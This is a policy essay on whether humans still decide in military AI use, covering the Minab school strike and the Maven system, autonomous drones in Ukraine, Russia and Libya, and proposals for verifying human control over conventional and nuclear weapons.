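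The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and the Guard's navy still used other buildings on the same block. Just Security considers those buildings a lawful target. The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to preliminary findings, American officers created the coordinates for the strike using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

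Recent satellite images showed that the site had changed. Chennamkulath (2026) reports in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and that there was a playground with sports markings. An intelligence analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the database that targeting staff used.

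### Was the software to blame?

One explanation, from sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, is that people made the mistake and the software had little to do with it. Reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

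Bloomberg's investigation, which EconoTimes summarises, gives Maven a larger role. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

Other reports point to decisions by senior officials. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts.

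These explanations are compatible. The outdated record came first and could have misled a planner working without AI. Maven then passed the error on, along with a recommendation, while staff were working through a great many targets. But if CNN's sources are right, automation bias explains only part of what happened. Officials accepted the computer's recommendations but ignored its warnings that the data were old, which suggests that they trusted it mainly when it helped them go faster.

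The United States chose when to start the war, and checking the sites first would not have taken long. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare old and new images of a site, 17 analysts could check 1,000 sites in one ten-hour day. Some sites would take much longer, but a playground inside a supposed naval base is an obvious warning sign.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody checked. He said that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error, and that armed forces don't get features that would help prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

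### Palantir, Anthropic and the unpublished inquiry

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. This could be true in a narrow sense, because a program that correctly ranks sites using the records it receives has not malfunctioned. But the denial does not address whether the program made a bad record look more reliable than it was. The company had been willing to take credit for the campaign. During the fighting, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Bloomberg in remarks also broadcast by Democracy Now! that he expected people to look back on the campaign as a first for large-scale combat.

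Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). A company outside the military's classified systems may well not know. If so, his assurance describes how the system is supposed to work and is not evidence of what happened at Minab.

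David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though he was not reporting findings.

An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school, according to the agency's reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

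In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November. The need for further examination may explain a delay of some months, but not why officials would wait until after an election.

Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help, since software can compare thousands of images without getting tired. But one program may then check another's recommendation, and an officer who sees that a target has passed both may feel even less need to look at the images.

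A person almost certainly approved the Minab strike, so Central Command probably followed the rule as Cooper stated it. Whether the approval was more than a formality depends on what that person saw. If the screen showed only a label and a recommendation, the approval added very little. If it also showed a warning about old data and the person approved the strike anyway, a human did make the decision, but made it badly. The Pentagon's findings could settle this by revealing who approved the site, what information they had and how long they spent on it.

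The law of war requires more than human approval of a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The reported facts make a much stronger case that the United States broke its duty to verify the target than that it let a machine decide.

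### Ukraine's drones after the radio link fails

In Ukraine, radio jamming is the main pressure to reduce human control. An operator steering a drone by video can lose the picture seconds before impact, and many attacks would fail if a person had to steer until the end. With terminal guidance, the operator selects a target on the screen and the software locks on to it, so the drone keeps following the target even if the connection fails.

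Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times for *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso* said it always leaves the final decision to strike to a person, because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is too high. One developer said automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. In Pentagon data published in 2024, the Pentagon's Maven system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell to less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

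Those figures are now more than two years old, and the software has probably improved, which weakens the companies' reason for keeping people in charge. The statements also come from manufacturers, and an army can use a weapon in ways its maker didn't intend.

With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target, which meets the companies' rule, but that person may later be unable to call off the attack. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its connection 500 metres from a truck, it takes another 18 seconds to arrive. If the driver gets out with raised hands during that time, the operator cannot see the surrender or stop the drone.

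Soldiers have long used weapons they could not call back, such as artillery shells, but a shell goes where the gunner aimed it. A drone's software might lose sight of one truck behind a tree and lock on to another. The longer a drone flies alone, and the more objects it could mistake for its target, the less the original choice determines what it hits. The problem is minor when the drone flies alone for eighteen seconds over an open road, but it would be serious if the drone did so for ten minutes over a village.

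In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final groups of targets by hand on their screens, according to Just Security. Each quadcopter could then adjust its flight after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with its own cameras and software, and detonate on impact.

People chose the type of target and the location, but in some cases the drone may have chosen which aircraft to hit. This appears to fit the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, because operators had selected specific groups of targets. Parked bombers on a military airfield are close to the easiest case, because they don't move and almost everything of that shape is a lawful target. The operators probably did make a real choice, and recordings from their screens would show how specific it was.

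### Russia's V2U

Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, is a much clearer case of a machine that may choose its own targets. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It can reportedly detect, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming blocks all radio control.

Ukrainian intelligence has an interest in making Russian weapons look dangerous and lawless, though it has also had the chance to study the drones. Knowing what a drone can do also doesn't establish how Russian units use it. A crew could load a picture of a particular fuel depot before launch, in which case a person chose the target. It could also tell the drone to attack any vehicle it finds in a district, in which case no person would approve the target.

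Even that would not clearly break a Russian rule. Russia holds the human decision-maker responsible for a use of force, and it could argue that the officer who launched the drone made the decision. The V2U therefore shows that a state gives up little by promising human responsibility for an attack instead of human approval of the target. V2Us captured intact might still contain their mission files, which could show whether crews give them a specific target or only an area to search.

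### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a weapon attacked people without human approval comes from Libya's second civil war. A 2021 UN report described how Libyan government forces had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. The drones reportedly attacked without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that they had acted fully autonomously.

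The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes from start to finish. That describes the intended use, and somebody in Libya may have used the drone differently. But the missing data connection does not prove autonomy, because a drone with terminal guidance also needs no connection once its operator has locked it on to a target. The two kinds of attack would look the same from the ground.

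It is therefore impossible to say whether anyone in Libya broke a rule on human approval, or even whether the forces involved had one. Flight records might show whether an operator had selected the convoy before the connection ended. STM or the Libyan units would be the most likely to have them, and both have reasons to keep them private.

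## Can anyone check that a human still decides?

The armed forces and companies with the best evidence about who chose the targets in Gaza, Libya and Minab might also be embarrassed by it. Arms control treaties have often dealt with this problem by letting each side send its own inspectors, but inspection works much better for missiles than for decisions.

### Why a missile is easier to check

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Experts from either side could repeat the measurement and get the same answer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a comparable test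 for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence about a model's behaviour that all experts would accept.

Human approval is even harder to check, because a single setting may determine whether a weapon requires it. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that turning a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one could be as simple as flipping a software switch. An inspector could confirm the setting only at the time of the inspection. Reading the code would not solve this, since Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no autonomous option. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, added that programmers can deliberately obscure code, and that even clearly written code can be hard to interpret.

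The result of an attack does not show whether a human made the decision either, because a destroyed truck looks the same whether an operator or a drone chose the target. Some of the relevant facts are also not recorded in any machine. Inspectors with full access to the software in the invented strike on the drilling rig would find a working "approve" button, but they could not tell whether the major had twenty seconds or ten minutes for each target, because that depends on staffing and orders.

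States also have good reasons for secrecy about nuclear weapons. A government that explained exactly how its warning centre reaches its president would help an enemy cut the connection. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control over one another's nuclear weapons.

Outsiders can still learn something about what a state is building. Gubrud and Altmann expect powerful autonomous weapons to need large test programmes that would be difficult to hide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions. This is mildly reassuring, although a military may not publish requests for its most secret projects.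 Tests and requests for proposals also don't show how a crew uses its equipment on a particular day.

### Sealed records of each attack

Since nobody can prove that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode, Gubrud and Altmann would instead have states prove, after a suspicious attack, that a person ordered it. Their design relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, and the code does not reveal what the file contains. The system would work like this:

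1. The operator's console records the commands, the images on the screen and a video of the operator's hands, along with codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. The state keeps the record. A tamper-proof box on the console, built to a published design, stores the record's hash and the time of the order to attack.
3. That box sends the hash to a second box on the weapon, which logs the moment of firing. If the weapon fired before the order, the order cannot have caused the attack.
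4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically to check the boxes and collect the hashes.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the record and compares it with the hash. An altered record will not match.

Such records could have settled the argument about the Kargu-2 in Libya, because they would contain a matching order for any attack an operator had started.

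In the invented strike, investigators would see the major's click, the "rocket launcher" label and the score of 88 per cent. But Gubrud and Altmann propose keeping only a short segment of the data from just before the order. If that segment lasted ten seconds, nobody could tell whether the major had studied the truck for ten seconds or ten minutes. They also want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment. The major would not meet that requirement, and a long enough record would show this.

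A state could cheat by using weapons it had never registered, which would have no boxes. It could also have an officer press "approve" for everything the software selected. The hash would prove that nobody had changed the record afterwards, but not that the officer had thought about the decision. Gubrud suggests that inspectors might also open some records at random, which would stop a state from keeping good records only for attacks likely to attract attention.

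An enemy who stole a full set of hashes could learn how often an army had fired and when, because each hash has a timestamp. Gubrud and Altmann say that stolen hashes would be gibberish to an enemy, but this is true only of their contents. Opening a record would also reveal how much the army's sensors can detect. An army might accept these disclosures in peacetime, but probably not during a war, when the records would matter most.

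A newer idea is to build the check into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices that would let other states verify what an AI chip is doing, and suggests engineers might adapt them for drones. A state could switch off the verification at any moment and break its promise, but the arrangement might still last if both sides wanted it and each could do the same in response.

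An inquiry after a nuclear launch would come too late, so the proposals for nuclear weapons focus on what states could do beforehand.

### Disclosing where AI sits in nuclear command

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts about what AI they use in nuclear command and how they limit the risks. The idea builds on resolution 80/23. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) also called for independent audits.

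A useful report might disclose that software sorts satellite images, that two analysts check every alert, and that the software has no physical connection to the launch system. Kimball calls this kind of separation a "firebreak". Rivals could compare reports from year to year and ask, for example, why only one analyst now checks each alert.

A dishonest government could leave programs out of its report. The American nuclear command system has more than 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so outsiders would struggle to notice a missing one. An accurate report could also mislead, because the two analysts might approve every alert without looking at it.

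Even a complete list might miss the most influential software. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders must also examine conventional sensors, intelligence systems and seemingly unrelated programs such as Maven. A president would rely on all of these to decide whether an attack is under way.

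For nuclear weapons, this proposal would require states to give up more secrecy than any of the others. An enemy who knew which program sorted the warning data would know which program to sabotage. States could describe functions instead of naming components, but vaguer reports would be easier to falsify. Firebreaks are probably the best subject for an audit, since a missing connection is easier to confirm than good judgement, but the auditor would still need access to some of a state's most secret equipment.

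### Internal fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a government's own examination of its safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The United States conducted one in 2022, according to Su and colleagues. In February 2026 the European Leadership Network's statement *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026) urged every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards, and suggested such reviews as one way to do it. The signatories were former officials and experts, including a former commander of India's nuclear forces and a former chief of Pakistan's army. They stressed that stronger national safeguards would not need "any negotiation, treaty, or verification".

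Nikita Gryazin, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), wants reviewers to test whether someone could corrupt an AI system's data or output, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. He would repeat the reviews as the technology changes. The Federation of American Scientists proposes testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, as they might be in a real crisis. Those tests could reveal changes in practice that comparing documents would miss.

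A competent review of the Minuteman force in the 1970s should have found the all-zero codes quickly. But the Air Force was still denying the problem to Congress decades later, which is a good reason to choose reviewers from outside the command that runs the weapons.

Rivals would learn much less from the review than the government itself would. A published summary might report that reviewers ran 40 exercises and made 12 recommendations, nine of which the government had carried out. Nobody abroad could check those numbers, and a government could publish a summary of a review that never happened. Such a brief summary would reveal almost nothing secret, but it would also provide little reassurance. The main benefit of the review is that a government may find faults it didn't know about, which would be useful even if no rival believed the summary.

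### Technical talks between rivals

Talks could at least establish what each government means by human control. The United States and China took some small steps in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Under that wording, one person's approval of a war could satisfy the promise for a thousand strikes on its first day. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military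 AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

Specialists could work out some of the detail. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. They cite as models the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea and the 1989 agreement on preventing dangerous military activities. Both covered behaviour that the other side could often observe directly.

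For nuclear warning, officers from both countries could work through an invented false alarm in which a satellite shows five missiles and the radars show none. Each side would explain who sees the alert, how much time that person has, and who can cancel it. A delegation could lie, but it would have to tell specialists the same lie for years. Each side could decide how much to reveal, although refusing to answer might point to a weakness.

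Progress would probably be slow. American officials worked for a couple of years to get China to accept the single sentence in the Biden–Xi statement, and a former official told ChinaTalk that he would not even call it an agreement.

### The Rome appeal

*Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and researchers from leading AI companies, met at the papal villas outside Rome in July 2026. Their declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), demands that no automated system ever make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also calls for fail-safe reviews, more time to make decisions, and a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command.

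"Reckless" is a poor basis for a treaty unless negotiators define it, because every government will consider its own use of AI careful. The laureates want states to verify cuts in nuclear arsenals but did not propose a way to verify human control. Gryazin thinks that a treaty deserves serious consideration but would take a long time, and that states should meanwhile exchange their principles for human control and notify one another of exercises involving autonomous systems. These steps would reveal few secrets, but neither would be strong evidence of human control by itself.

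The appeal for more decision time may be the most useful part, because outsiders could check some of it. Inspectors could confirm that a state stores its warheads away from its missiles, though not that a leader thought carefully. A leader who needs hours to prepare a launch has less reason to let software hurry the decision. A state might still cheat by secretly keeping a few missiles armed. The main drawback is that its forces would be less ready for war, and governments that fear a surprise attack would object that the enemy could destroy the stored warheads.

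### Who can check from inside

A state's own lawyers, inspectors and journalists can see things that a rival state cannot. Some will notice if the wording of a promise changes, but fewer will notice if people stop making the decisions while the wording stays the same. The table is an assessment based mainly on American practice.

| Who checks | Formal change | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons lawyers | Yes, if it affects a weapon they review | Rarely, because they mostly finish before crews use the weapon |
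| Testing offices | Only if it changes what they must test | Yes, if they test real crews in realistic conditions |
| Inspectors general | Yes, including secret rules | Yes, through logs and interviews |
| Legislatures | Yes, where the law requires notice | Sometimes, if officials answer their questions |
| Courts | Yes, if someone can bring a case | Occasionally, if judges order the release of evidence |
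| The press | Yes, for published or leaked texts | Yes, through insiders, but often after people have died |

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to review whether new weapons would be legal. The United States has not joined, but its own rules require similar reviews. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous system may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. The lawyers reviewing it therefore have to judge in advance situations that a commander would otherwise have assessed at the time. In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, Boulanin warns that these reviews need significant money and technical skill, and recommends that states share what they learn. Lawyers might never review a program that only recommends targets if the army does not class it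 as a weapon.

Testing offices have the best chance of catching a change in practice before it kills anyone. A tester could hide 50 wrong recommendations among 1,000 and count how many a tired crew rejects. The tester would know which recommendations were wrong, which ordinary override rates don't show.

The Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, responsible for testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports. The draft would also have the Pentagon assess whether AI is eroding essential military skills. That assessment and the draft's record-keeping rules could help show whether officers can still overrule the software.

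Inspectors general, who investigate American government departments from within, can read classified orders and interview the people who carried them out. They could establish how long officers spent on each target, which outsiders still cannot do for Gaza or Minab. But the defence secretary can stop an investigation that touches on sensitive operations, as long as Congress is told. Trump also dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

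Legislatures depend heavily on what officials tell them. Congress gets notice of changes to Directive 3000.09, but by late November it had received nothing in response to its demand for the Minab findings. British ministers have answered questions about nuclear AI by repeating their promise.

American courts have usually stayed out of targeting decisions. In 2017 an appeals court dismissed a case brought by relatives of two men killed by a drone in Yemen, ruling that the strike was a political question that judges could not review. But a lawsuit did force the release of Obama's drone rules.

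Journalists depend on insiders who are willing to talk, as some did about Gaza. They have even less to work with when they cover nuclear command, because a badly run warning centre leaves no wreckage unless something goes terribly wrong.

### Is an unverifiable promise worth anything?

Sceptics argue that a state loses nothing by making or breaking these promises. Su and colleagues cite experts who believe that commitments to human control provide "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules. Sceptics expect a government to abandon its promise as soon as waiting for a person looks more dangerous than trusting a machine.

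AI Frontiers predicts the opposite about nuclear launch. It argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to surrender the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders would be even less willing, and in China one man holds the power to order a launch. In a democracy, a proposal to hand the decision to AI would cause a public outcry. If this is right, the promise is believable even though it was easy to make and nobody can check it.

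States keep some promises that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect even though the bans have no compliance measures. However, those weapons leave distinctive injuries, so a doctor may be able to tell that someone broke the rule. An attack that no human approved leaves no such evidence, and automation may offer a much larger military advantage than either weapon.

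A nuclear crisis would test both arguments. AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and respond, and that manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten. Suppose a government once had 20 minutes, of which analysts used eight to compare satellite and radar data, advisers used four to prepare a briefing, and the president had the remaining eight. If a new missile leaves only nine minutes, the analysts and advisers would still need 12. Software that did their work in one minute would give the president eight minutes again.

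A president determined to keep the launch decision therefore has a strong reason to automate the work that comes before it. The optimists are probably right that leaders will not give up the final decision, and the sceptics are right to doubt promises about the analysts. A state could automate the analysts' work without breaking a promise about "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. A promise that covers "informing" the decision would be hardest to keep when an error would be most dangerous.

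The pressure is weaker for a state that can wait. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines that are hard to find, so a prime minister who received an uncertain warning would not have to fire before the missiles landed. The promise that a human will decide is harder to keep for a government that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first few minutes of an attack.

Cold War leaders who feared a surprise attack on their capitals gave up some control over nuclear weapons, through Eisenhower's secret orders and the Soviet Perimeter system. In both countries, leaders' self-interest was a better guide to what they did than their public statements, and it favoured trusting other people over machines.

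The sceptics have a much stronger case on conventional weapons, where self-interest often favours giving up human control. A state can lose control of one drone without losing control of its arsenal, and where jamming is heavy, drones that wait for approval may never hit anything. If the enemy's drones are choosing their own targets, commanders will find it hard to explain to their soldiers why their own drones must wait.

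A public promise also gives domestic critics something to hold a government to. They could not use it during a nine-minute crisis, but governments choose the software, staff and procedures for such a crisis years in advance. If Britain planned to replace the people who check its warning data, a member of Parliament could ask how that fits with "human political control" at all times. The minister would have to answer, but the member would first need to find out about the plan. A similar promise would help critics much less in Russia and China, where they have little power to demand an answer.
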